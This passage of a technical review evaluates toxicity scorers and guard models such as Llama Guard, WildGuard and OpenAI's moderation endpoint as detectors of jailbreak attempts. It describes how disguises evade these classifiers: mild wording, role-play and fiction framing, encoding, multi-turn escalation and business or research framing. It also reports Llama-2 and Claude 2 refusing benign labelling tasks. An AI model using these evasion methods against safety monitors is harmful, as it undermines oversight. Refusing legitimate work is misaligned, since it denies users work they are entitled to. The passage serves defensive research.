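| Jigsaw's online comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 4.7% |
| ToxiGen, statements written by GPT-3 | 20.4% | 61.3% | 80.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, sentences from the web | 36.9% | 67.5% | 37.7% |
| ConvAbuse, conversations with three chatbots | 59.5% | 46.7% | 32.3% |
| All six combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 5.1% |
| ToxicChat's training half | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

The model was the same each time, so the gap between 5.1% and 83.5% comes from the data. One likely reason is that a model trained on comments learns which words tend to appear in abusive ones, and some of ToxicChat's prompts contain no such words. Lin and colleagues give the example of a courteous request to rank races by IQ. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports a similar problem with Perspective, which gave consistently low scores to chatbot replies about terrorism, drugs and weapons that human judges and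 GPT-4 considered harmful.

Abusive comments are usually explicit, whereas a jailbreak prompt may describe a character or a game and leave the harmful part implicit. ToxicChat's annotators labelled such prompts as toxic because of what the user was trying to obtain, so a model trained on their labels could learn how jailbreak prompts are typically phrased. The older datasets had few or no such examples.

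The third difference is the type of text, or domain. Chatbot users mostly ask questions and give instructions, while commenters state opinions. Markov and colleagues saw the effect of domain when they built OpenAI's endpoint. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. A model trained on public data scored 0.417 at detecting hate in OpenAI's real traffic. Synthetic examples raised this to 0.551, and 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.843.

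The model trained on ToxiGen is an exception to the pattern. It flagged 80% of the jailbreak prompts but only about 22% of all prompts, so unlike HateBERT it distinguished jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. ToxiGen deliberately includes implicit hate, which may have taught the model to rely less on slurs. The model might also have responded to a stylistic feature that jailbreak prompts share with machine-written text. However, four in five of its flags were on non-toxic prompts, and the ability to distinguish jailbreak prompts disappeared when Lin and colleagues combined ToxiGen with the other five datasets.

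The 83.5% figure is probably too optimistic for later logs. Both halves of ToxicChat come from the same two weeks on the same website, and users copy exploits from one another, so near-identical prompts may appear in both halves.

The model also does not distinguish jailbreak attempts from other toxic prompts. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 330 prompts, of which about 72 were jailbreak prompts. Using its flag rate to estimate the prevalence of jailbreak attempts would give a figure almost four times too high, despite the model's high recall.

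### Why the chatbot's reply added little

Lin and colleagues found that adding the chatbot's reply to the prompt did not improve detection. Their model flagged 83.5% of jailbreak prompts when trained and tested on prompts alone and 82.8% with prompts and replies together, a difference well within the variation between runs. With replies alone, it flagged only 54.4%. They had expected replies to help, since a refusal or a toxic answer might indicate a harmful prompt.

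One possible reason is that the reply to a first message often comes before the user has sent a payload, so it adds little to what is already in the prompt. In each jailbreak example in their paper, Vicuna accepts the role the user has given it and offers to help, but produces nothing forbidden. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), ToxicChat's labels are also hard to reduce to a single verdict of safe or unsafe when the chatbot refuses a jailbreak attempt, because the prompt is harmful and the reply is not.

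### Messages that OpenAI's endpoint had missed

Zheng and colleagues examined the endpoint's misses in LMSYS-Chat-1M by selecting 110 messages that version 005 had not flagged and labelling them by hand in the endpoint's five main categories. They call the messages toxic, but the set includes 25 non-toxic ones. They scored several models by micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all five categories before calculating F1. The first column shows results with instructions alone, and the second with instructions and one worked example.

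| Model | Instructions only | With one example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, version 006 | 0.36 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Vicuna-moderator-7B | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Claude 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The test shows that other models could recognise much of what version 005 had missed. It can't show how often the endpoint misses harmful messages, because Zheng and colleagues chose only messages it had missed. This selection also disadvantages version 006, which probably shares some of version 005's weaknesses. Llama-2 scored close to zero because it refused nearly all the labelling tasks, and Claude 2 refused some.

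Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B for content moderation to create Vicuna-moderator-7B. They trained it on the 1,000 highest-scoring flagged messages in each category, 1,000 ordinary messages, and explanations written by GPT-4. Although its training examples came largely from messages the moderation endpoint had flagged, the model detected harmful messages that the endpoint had missed. GPT-4's explanations may have helped, as may Vicuna's existing knowledge of language. The test set measures how well a model recognizes harmful content, but it has no label for jailbreak attempts.

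Shen and colleagues tested the endpoint against jailbreak prompts by adding it to ChatGPT as a filter. It cut the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43 percentage points, but it did not improve protection across all their jailbreak prompts. They tentatively attribute this failure to the endpoint's training data.

### OpenAI's newer models

In September 2024, OpenAI replaced its text-only moderation models with omni-moderation, which is built on GPT-4o and also accepts images. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports better accuracy in 98% of 40 languages tested and scores that correspond more closely to the probability of a policy violation. OpenAI also added two categories, "illicit" and "illicit/violent", for instructions or advice on wrongdoing. The endpoint can now flag a plain request for such advice, which is the payload of many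 jailbreak prompts.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint still has no category for the jailbreak exploit itself. In late November 2026, its developer guide listed 13 categories, all covering forms of harassment, hate, illicit behaviour, self-harm, sexual content or violence. The endpoint would have no basis for flagging an exploit sent on its own in neutral language. It would also miss every attempt to obtain the bakery's ginger cake recipe, since only the bakery's own rules forbid giving it out.

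ToxicChat tested a 2023 OpenAI moderation model, so its figures may not apply to omni-moderation. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an AUPRC for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with 0.747 for "illicit". OpenAI ran these tests when it released the model, and none used jailbreak prompts. Some newer benchmarks, such as *BELLS-O* (2026), score content moderation and jailbreak detection as separate tasks.

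OpenAI's endpoint still seems to miss many jailbroken replies. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), people judged 24.8% of one set of replies and 47.1% of another to be successful jailbreaks, while the endpoint flagged only 5.7% and 18.1%. Even if every flag was correct, its recall was only 23% on the first set and 38% on the second.

The endpoint can also flag harmless replies. OpenAI's *Moderation* warns that a refusal may trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Studies that count every flagged reply as a successful jailbreak, as Zheng and colleagues did, may therefore count some refusals as successes.

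### Changing versions and the end of Perspective

An online classifier can change without the researcher's knowledge. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured this for Perspective by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset originally scored before September 2020. In February 2023, 11,676 of the same prompts scored above 0.5, down from 21,744.

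Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark that had used Perspective for less than six months. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and one moved from 35th to 23rd place. Scores for another set of published results dropped by a large amount, and the researchers found no announcement from Perspective that could explain it. Jigsaw had said that it could not notify users of every update.

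Researchers could easily mistake an unannounced update for a change in user behaviour. If a researcher scored chat messages as they arrived and the flag rate halved from one year to the next, users might have become less abusive or Jigsaw might have retrained the model. Rescoring the older messages with the current version would separate the two explanations. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring for any comparison with earlier results, and advise researchers to publish the date they scored their texts.

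OpenAI's endpoint has a similar problem because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind it, and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the endpoint because the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" may change. However, OpenAI's API reference also lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which researchers can select and name in their papers. It does not list versions 005 and 006, so researchers cannot request them by name to repeat Zheng and colleagues' test.

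According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Researchers will then be unable to score new logs with Perspective, check published scores, or redo the Perspective-based filtering step in ToxicChat's annotation.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release identifies each record but doesn't include its text, so researchers must obtain the texts from the original datasets. Detoxify will remain available and its downloaded models do not change, but it cannot simply replace Perspective in a series of measurements. Its training data also come from Jigsaw, but its models are different, so the same threshold will flag different messages.

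The closure also affects published flag rates. Correcting such a rate requires Perspective's recall and false-positive rate on messages from the same log. To measure these, researchers need human labels and Perspective scores for a sample of those messages. They can add the labels later, but they must collect any unsaved scores before the service closes.

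## Guard models: Llama Guard, WildGuard and their successors

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe under a written policy. It takes its categories as part of the input, whereas researchers who use Perspective API or OpenAI's moderation endpoint have to accept the provider's categories. Most later guard models follow the pattern set by Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023.

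### From a category list to a score

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an input with four parts, in this order: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model continues this text as any language model would, by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its first token should be "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it adds a line with the numbers of the violated categories.

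The probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as the score. The model computes a raw value z, called a logit, for every token. If all tokens other than the two verdicts are ignored, the score is

score = e^(z_unsafe) ÷ (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

When the logit for "unsafe" is 2.2 higher than the logit for "safe", the score is 0.90. Researchers can apply any threshold to this score, and those who record only the more likely word are using a threshold of 0.5.

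In one of Inan and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply falls under the category for criminal planning. The model should consider only the listed categories, so if a researcher deletes that one, the correct verdict on the reply becomes "safe". Changing the list doesn't require retraining, so the bakery could also add a category for disclosing its ginger cake recipe, which no general-purpose list would include.

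The template for Llama Guard 4 12B in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* works the same way. It has 14 default categories, including violent crimes and election misinformation. None covers jailbreak attempts, though code interpreter abuse comes closest. A researcher could add a category for jailbreak attempts, but would have to measure its error rates separately because scores for the default categories do not apply to it.

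With this template, the model classifies only the last message and uses the earlier ones as context. Labelling every user message in a conversation therefore takes one run per message. The context can help when a user sends an exploit first and its payload later.

### How Meta trained Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues took opening messages from conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies from an Anthropic model. They replaced the original replies with new ones from an internal Llama model, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, specialists in attacking the company's own models, then labelled 13,997 pairs of prompt and reply using six harm categories. About half of the prompts (6,769) were unsafe, including 3,915 about criminal planning but only 89 about self-harm. Inan and colleagues used three quarters of the data to fine-tune the seven-billion-parameter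 version of Llama 2, a general language model, and kept the rest for testing.

Fine-tuning on a fixed list of harm categories might have taught the model to ignore the list and memorise what its developers considered harmful. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues randomly removed categories that an example did not violate. In other examples they removed every violated category and changed the label to "safe", so the correct label depended on the list as well as the text. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them.

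The test of how well the model adapts used 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. The table gives the AUPRC of each method.

| Method | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories and two to four examples of each | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.856 |

Replacing Llama Guard's categories with OpenAI's raised its score by only 0.01. The two policies overlap heavily, so the model had little to adapt to, and the test is weak evidence of how well it would adapt to policies that differ more. Llama Guard did worse when it had to name the right OpenAI category than when it only had to label a prompt unsafe.

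Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from its own test set but 0.626 on ToxicChat, which contains real chatbot prompts. OpenAI's endpoint scored 0.588 on ToxicChat and Perspective API scored 0.532. Further fine-tuning improved Llama Guard's performance, and with a fifth of ToxicChat's training data it did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all of it.

### WildGuard's three tasks and its training data

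WildGuard, which Rao and colleagues released in 2024, detects whether a prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Refusal needs its own label because a harmless reply is not necessarily a refusal. For example, if a user asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), the correct answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless.

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a reply. A prompt that appears once with a refusal and once with a compliant reply counts as two items. The table groups the items by source.

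| Source | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, plain | 22,575 | 8,948 | 31,523 |
| Synthetic, adversarial | 20,267 | 20,089 | 40,356 |
| Older datasets written by annotators | 2,130 | 7,361 | 9,491 |
| Real users' prompts | 944 | 944 | 1,888 |
| Examples built around hard-to-classify replies | – | – | 3,501 |

Some of the plain harmless prompts resemble harmful requests. One asks for the social security number of Captain Ahab, a character in *Moby-Dick*. Such examples make the model less likely to flag a prompt because of a single alarming phrase.

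To make the adversarial prompts, Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation API to find potentially harmful messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. GPT-4 then separated what each user wanted from the tactics used to get it. The researchers had a model rewrite a plain prompt using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. They did this to both harmless and harmful prompts, so the training data contain about equal numbers of each in the style of a jailbreak.

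### What the model inherits from its labels

Real users' prompts make up only 2% of WildGuard's training items, but when Rao and colleagues left them out, the model's F1 on ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts, fell from 70.8 to 60.5. OpenAI's moderation API supplied the labels for these prompts, though it scored only 25.4 on ToxicChat. WildGuard could outperform the API because most of its other labels came from elsewhere, and because a model can learn how real users write even from imperfectly labelled prompts.

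The API's mistakes still enter the training data. In Lin and colleagues' 2023 test on ToxicChat, about 16% of its flags were wrong and about 6% of the prompts it left unflagged were toxic. At those rates, about 150 of WildGuard's 944 "harmful" prompts and 60 of its 944 "harmless" ones would have the wrong label. The true numbers may differ, since Rao and colleagues drew their prompts from other logs. The 60 wrongly labelled harmless would matter more for detecting jailbreak attempts, because the API tends to miss politely worded requests, and labelling them harmless trains WildGuard to miss similar ones.

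The API also affected which tactics WildGuard was trained on. Rao and colleagues searched for tactics only in messages that the API had selected, so exploits in neutral language were less likely to be included. If WildGuard and the moderation API both leave a message unflagged, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that it is harmless than agreement between two independently trained tools.

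GPT-4 also supplied labels for the synthetic data and the older datasets. In an audit of 500 items, its labels matched the majority vote of human annotators 92% of the time for prompt harm, 82% for reply harm and 95% for refusal. The lower figure for reply harm is consistent with the weaker agreement among the annotators themselves on that question.

### Why harm is a poor stand-in for an attempt

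Llama Guard and WildGuard label harm, whether or not the user has tried to get around the rules. With a standard category list, they should flag a plain request for help with a burglary but not the bakery customer's play, since cake recipes are harmless. A jailbreak prompt may also contain nothing harmful if the user sends it without a request or first tests it on a trivial question.

WildGuardTest shows how far apart harm and disguise can be. It has 1,699 prompts with a final label for harm.

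| | Jailbreak style | Plain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 341 | 413 | 754 |
| Harmless | 455 | 490 | 945 |
| Total | 796 | 903 | 1,699 |

A perfect harm classifier would flag the 754 harmful prompts and nothing else. If used to detect jailbreak-style prompts, it would have a recall of 43% (341 of 796) and a false-positive rate of 46% (413 of 903), slightly worse than flagging at random. Some of the 455 harmless prompts in jailbreak style might not count as jailbreak attempts, because their writers want nothing forbidden. If none of them counted, recall would be 100%, but 55% of the flags (413 of 754) would still be on harmful requests not written in jailbreak style.

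Rao and colleagues chose these proportions to test their model, and real logs would have different ones. Harm and disguise probably occur together more often in real logs, since few users have a reason to disguise a harmless request. Plain harmful requests may also be far more common than disguised ones, especially where the chatbot seldom refuses. The rate of harm flags could then be several times the rate of jailbreak attempts.

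Better training does not solve this problem, because a good guard model learns to disregard the jailbreak wording. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a guard model called Arbiter on WildGuard's data and tested it on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak-style prompts. It flagged 96.2% of the harmful prompts and 7.6% of the harmless ones. That is a good result for a harm classifier, though the test was fairly easy because the same method generated both WildJailbreak and WildGuard's adversarial training prompts. A researcher counting jailbreak attempts would want the model to flag both groups, since both use jailbreak tactics.

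### Current models on real users' prompts

Some newer guard models have labels for jailbreaks. One of the nine categories in Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025) is "Jailbreak", which applies only to user messages and covers content that "explicitly attempts to override the model's system prompt or model conditioning". This category is closer to a jailbreak attempt than any of Llama Guard's, but it would not clearly cover the customer's play, which doesn't explicitly try to override anything.

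GLiGuard, a small classifier from Zaratiana and colleagues, labels 11 jailbreak strategies separately from harm. It processes the text and candidate labels together instead of generating an answer word by word, which makes it up to 16 times faster than the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. GPT-4.1 wrote the strategy labels in GLiGuard's training data, but only for unsafe examples, so GLiGuard may have learned little about jailbreak attempts that carry a harmless request. Its published benchmark scores measure harm detection, and none is for ToxicChat.

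OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and reasons about it in text before giving a verdict. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the reasoning is slow and expensive to run. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its internal version should examine. A researcher who filtered a chatbot log this way would lose every jailbreak attempt that the small classifier missed.

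The F1 scores in the next table measure how well each model detects toxic prompts in ToxicChat, not the smaller group of prompts labeled as jailbreaking.

| Model | F1 on ToxicChat | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 61.6 | Rao and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 2 | 47.1 | Rao and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 53.8 | Qwen |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.3 | Qwen |
| WildGuard | 70.8 | Rao and colleagues |
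| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 68.9 | Qwen |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 82.8 | Qwen |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3 | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9 | OpenAI |

Newer or larger guard models sometimes perform worse than older or smaller ones. Llama Guard 4 scored below Llama Guard 3 on all seven English prompt benchmarks that Qwen used, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model did slightly better on ToxicChat than the larger one. Developers still compare new models with these older ones. *PGuard* (November 2026) includes Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard among its baselines.

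Qwen3Guard's two scores come from the same model, which labels each message safe, unsafe or "controversial". The strict mode counts controversial messages as unsafe, and the loose mode counts them as safe. The loose mode is 14 points better on ToxicChat, but the strict mode is 15 points better on another benchmark, Aegis (91.4 against 76.0). Qwen's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each benchmark, but a researcher with a new log does not know in advance which mode suits it. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an older model, PolyGuard.

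### False-positive rates

Few developers of guard models publish false-positive rates for real users' prompts. Islam and colleagues report them for three versions of Arbiter that share a base model and training method but differ in training data. Before giving a verdict, Arbiter writes the best argument that a prompt is safe, the best argument that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. The flag rates below are calculated from the error rates for a test set of 5,083 prompts, 362 of them toxic.

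| Training data | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.0% | 22.1% | 67% | 8.3% |
| WildGuard's data | 5.2% | 12.2% | 56% | 11.1% |
| ToxicChat | 2.3% | 9.7% | 75% | 8.5% |

The true rate of toxic prompts is 7.1%, so all three versions overestimate it, and the one trained on WildGuard's data overestimates it by more than 50%. More than half of the prompts in those data are harmful, which may have made the model flag too many prompts. In preliminary experiments, the Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe training examples changed a model's label for some borderline prompts from unsafe to safe.

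As with OpenAI's endpoint, the number of missed toxic prompts gives a lower limit on how many of the 91 jailbreak prompts each version caught. The version trained on WildGuard's data missed 44 toxic prompts, so it caught at least 47 jailbreak prompts, or 52%. The version trained on Aegis 2.0 missed 80, so it caught at least 11.

Reasoning also makes Arbiter slower. It took 0.66 seconds per prompt on one high-end processor, compared with 0.07 seconds for a comparable model that gives its verdict immediately. At those speeds, a million prompts would take nearly eight days instead of 19 hours.

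For Llama Guard 4, the model card on NVIDIA's website gives a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11% on English text. Meta measured these in an in-house test of chatbot replies, so they cannot be used to correct a flag rate for user messages. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy figures for prompts, which imply false-positive rates of 43% for Llama Guard 3, 36% for Llama Guard 4 and 8% for WildGuard. These rates are unreliable because the paper lists all 1,725 WildGuardTest prompts as harmless, although 754 are labeled harmful in the original data. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 4's false-positive rate cannot exceed about 15%, because a higher rate would make its F1 of 51.3 impossible even with perfect recall.

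### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the messages with a score of 0.9 are harmful. A guard model's score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as its next word, which may not match the frequency of harmful messages in a particular log.

One reason, as with Perspective's scores, is that harmful messages are much rarer in logs. Suppose Llama Guard were perfectly calibrated on its own prompts, 48% of which were unsafe, and that harmful and harmless messages in a log looked like those in its training data. The correction multiplies the odds of harm by the ratio of the log's odds to the training data's:

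odds in the log = [0.9 ÷ 0.1] × [(0.071 ÷ 0.929) ÷ (0.484 ÷ 0.516)] ≈ 0.73

In a log where 7.1% of prompts are harmful, as in ToxicChat, a prompt that scores 0.9 would then have a 42% chance of being harmful. The chance that it is a jailbreak attempt would be different.

Fine-tuning can also push scores too close to 0 or 1. Zaratiana and colleagues noticed overconfident predictions in early experiments with GLiGuard and added a training term to discourage them. They evaluated the model by F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which does not measure whether the change calibrated its scores.

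AUPRC does not measure calibration either, because it depends only on how a model ranks messages. Squaring every score would turn 0.9 into 0.81 but leave AUPRC unchanged. Developers sometimes use "calibrating a threshold" to mean choosing a suitable cut-off, as *PGuard* does with held-out data. A score above that cut-off still has no fixed meaning as a probability.

Scores from models that reason before giving a label need particular care. Arbiter states which of its two cases is more convincing before it writes the final label, and the label matched that choice in 99.5% of the examples that Islam and colleagues checked. The label's probability may therefore mainly reflect its consistency with the preceding text, even when the prompt is ambiguous.

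Researchers can check calibration by having people label a random sample of messages from each band of scores. If they label 84 of 200 messages with scores near 0.9 as harmful, then about 42% of the messages in that log with such scores are harmful. The result holds only for the same model and category list, because changing either can change every score. To check calibration for jailbreak attempts, annotators would have to label whether each message is an attempt instead of whether it is harmful.

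## Attempts disguised as role-play, fiction or code

Recall figures for harmful requests usually average over plain and disguised ones, and many classifiers do much worse on the disguised ones. Role-play, fiction and code hide a request in different ways, so a classifier that reliably detects harmful requests in stories may still miss them in encoded text.

### How a disguise hides a request

Some users disguise a request by choosing mild words. A customer who wants a bakery's ginger cake recipe might ask what the baker weighs out for "the usual December treat", without mentioning a recipe or ginger cake. Toxicity scorers are the most vulnerable because they depend on abusive wording, but guard models also rely on words that signal a harmful request. When Zaratiana and colleagues inspected the errors of GLiGuard, their small safety classifier, they found missed requests for harmful misinformation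 phrased as ordinary writing tasks.

A harmful request can also be a small part of a long text, such as 15 words in a 600-word story. Several prompts that GLiGuard missed hid a request in an elaborate story or role-play, and Zaratiana and colleagues suspect that the story's length and sophistication diluted the signs of harm. OpenAI's 2023 moderation model often based its score on a few offensive words in a long text, so length alone need not defeat a classifier. Dilution probably matters most when the request is also mildly worded.

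A fictional frame changes what the user appears to ask for. The customer who wants a play about a baker is literally asking for a scene, which few policies forbid. To flag the message, a classifier has to infer that the scene would contain the recipe. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) trained Llama Guard 3 to write a short analysis of the user's intent before its verdict. The new model caught 29 harmful prompts that two versions without the analysis had missed, and 27 of these were in jailbreak style. In one, the user asks a detective in a noir story for a thorough background check and dismisses privacy as irrelevant to the story.

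*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) shows that role-play can stop a chatbot from refusing a harmful request even when the request remains plainly visible. A classifier may still catch such a prompt.

Encoding and translation produce text unlike most of a classifier's training data. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families. The encoding and obfuscation family includes misspellings, words broken up by punctuation, lookalike letters from other alphabets, computer encodings and languages with little training data. These disguises leave the classifier few familiar words, while a more capable chatbot may still understand the message. Code can have the same effect if the prompt looks like a programming task and the request appears only in encrypted form. *DecipherGuard* (2025) found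 that existing guard models became less effective when researchers applied ten kinds of disguise to 1,879 unsafe prompts. It identifies obfuscated text as a particular weakness of Llama Guard.

Every classifier also has a maximum input length. If the software cuts off the end of a longer text, as Perspective API does, it removes any payload placed there. Researchers can divide a long message into overlapping pieces and score each one, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false flag. The tests described below do not separate misses caused by cut-off text from other misses.

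### Requests spread over several messages

A user can also split a request across several messages. The bakery customer might ask which spices suit winter cakes, then which of them the bakery buys, then how much of each goes into one tin. If a classifier processes each message separately, each looks like small talk about baking. The last message may be as short as "And the sugar?", which can't be understood without the earlier ones.

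*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes two sources of multi-message jailbreak conversations for testing. Crescendo is an automated attack that escalates through innocent-looking requests until the conversation has enough shared context for the harmful one. MHJ is a collection of 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. They exploit the flow of a conversation in ways that automated single-message attacks do not. The paper concludes that detectors need to consider earlier messages.

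*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) measures how much earlier messages help by running the same detector on each user message alone and then on each message together with the user's earlier ones. A conversation counted as flagged if the detector flagged it at any point. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations.

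| Input | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 9 of 142 (6.3%) | 42 of 82 (51.2%) |
| Each message with earlier user messages | 6 of 142 (4.2%) | 18 of 82 (22.0%) |

Reading the earlier messages mainly reduced the detector's false alarms. A question that looks suspicious on its own may be clearly innocent in context. The detector missed only three fewer harmful conversations, a difference too small to rule out chance. It also missed few when it read single messages, partly because it flagged so much.

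Many evaluations still score guard models one turn at a time. *SafeDream* (2026) takes a guard model's highest score on any single turn as its score for the whole conversation. Under this rule, a classifier will miss an attempt that no single turn reveals.

An alternative is to train a classifier on whole conversations. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one that condenses each turn into a compact representation and then detects patterns across turns. On 14,038 conversations, it reached an F1 of 0.94, 0.07 higher than the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.7, and produced half as many false positives. The researchers work for the security company Zscaler and tested their own detector, so its advantage may be smaller on other logs.

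### Plain and jailbreak-style prompts in WildGuardTest

The best-known comparison of plain and disguised requests uses WildGuardTest, whose synthetic jailbreak-style prompts combine tactics from real chat logs. The table gives the F1 scores Rao and colleagues measured for detecting harmful prompts in the plain and disguised groups. Both groups contain similar proportions of harmless prompts.

| Tool | Plain | Jailbreak style |
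|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 16.3 | 6.8 |
| Llama Guard | 70.5 | 32.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6 | 46.1 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4 | 93.4 | 81.6 |
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 |

Every tool did worse on the jailbreak-style prompts, and the F1 scores of OpenAI's endpoint and the first Llama Guard fell by more than half. Rao and colleagues do not report recall separately, but an F1 of 32.6 is consistent with a recall of about 20% if most flags were correct. A program that flagged every jailbreak-style prompt would have an F1 of 60, higher than the score of either Llama Guard model. That program would be useless for counting attempts, but it would score this high because F1 penalizes false alarms only lightly when nearly half of the prompts are harmful.

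Aegis-Guard's small drop has a similar explanation. When Rao and colleagues used Aegis-Guard to filter another model's conversations, the share of harmless jailbreak-style prompts that ended in a refusal rose from 0% to 16%. With WildGuard as the filter, the share was 0.4%.

WildGuard had an advantage because its training data came from the same process as the test prompts. Rao and colleagues retrained it without the jailbreak-style examples, and its F1 on jailbreak-style prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1. That is still 31 points above Llama Guard 2's score, so most of WildGuard's lead must come from something other than those examples. One reason may be that its remaining training data covered the same categories of harm as the test.

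These results are from 2024, but a later Llama Guard model shows the same weakness. Lin, You and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Llama Guard 3 model compressed to use less memory and with their own version of it. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| | Llama Guard 3 | Reflect-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, plain prompts | 78.7% | 81.6% |
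| Recall, jailbreak-style prompts | 51.3% | 92.1% |
| False-positive rate, plain prompts | 2% | 3% |
| False-positive rate, jailbreak-style prompts | 7% | 28% |

Llama Guard 3 misses 21% of plain harmful prompts and 49% of disguised ones. It flags 37% of all plain prompts, harmful or benign, but only 26% of all jailbreak-style prompts, so its flags do not reliably indicate jailbreak attempts.

Reflect-Guard's analysis greatly raises recall, but its training may exaggerate the benefit. Half of its 1,000 training examples came from the training portion of the same dataset, and 77% of the examples were harmful, which may have made it more likely to flag doubtful prompts.

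Zaratiana and colleagues report only overall F1 on WildGuardTest for newer guard models. Llama Guard 4 scores 73.0, below the 77.0 that Lin, You and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard scores 88.9, the same as WildGuard. On a wider set of benchmarks, *RealGuard* (2026) reports recall of about 63% to 64% on harmful requests for both Llama Guard 3 and 4, so the newer version appears to be no better at finding them.

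A disguise does not always lower recall. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports results on S-Eval, a safety benchmark with separate plain and attack prompts. The larger Llama Guard 3 caught 43% of the plain prompts and 42% of the attack prompts, while Llama Guard 4 caught 36% of the plain prompts and 45% of the attack prompts. Both models missed more than half of the plain prompts, so there was less recall for a disguise to reduce. Some attack wording may also look suspicious enough to be flagged.

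### Miss rates by type of disguise

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, including 145 newly written ones. The miss rates below combine the verdicts of all ten models.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Framed as a business task | 28 | 87% |
| Manipulation through trust or authority | 10 | 82% |
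| Framed as research | 47 | 74% |
| Jailbreak prompts collected from the web | 401 | 46% |
| Plain harmful requests, by category of harm | 100 | 8–24% |

Professional framing appears to get past guard models more often than role-play does, but the labels make this uncertain. Young published a few of the new prompts, and some are hardly harmful. In one, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks about the process for accessing a vendor database, which a guard model could reasonably classify as safe. Young reports a kappa of 0.89 for the labels, but this measures agreement among the annotators, not whether a guard model's policy would forbid the requests.

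The 46% for collected jailbreak prompts has a different problem, because Young counted all of them as prompts that a guard model should block. Many came from Shen and colleagues' collection, where most reusable exploits contain no harmful request. A model that looks for harmful content may correctly find none in them, but this is still a miss if the aim is to count jailbreak attempts.

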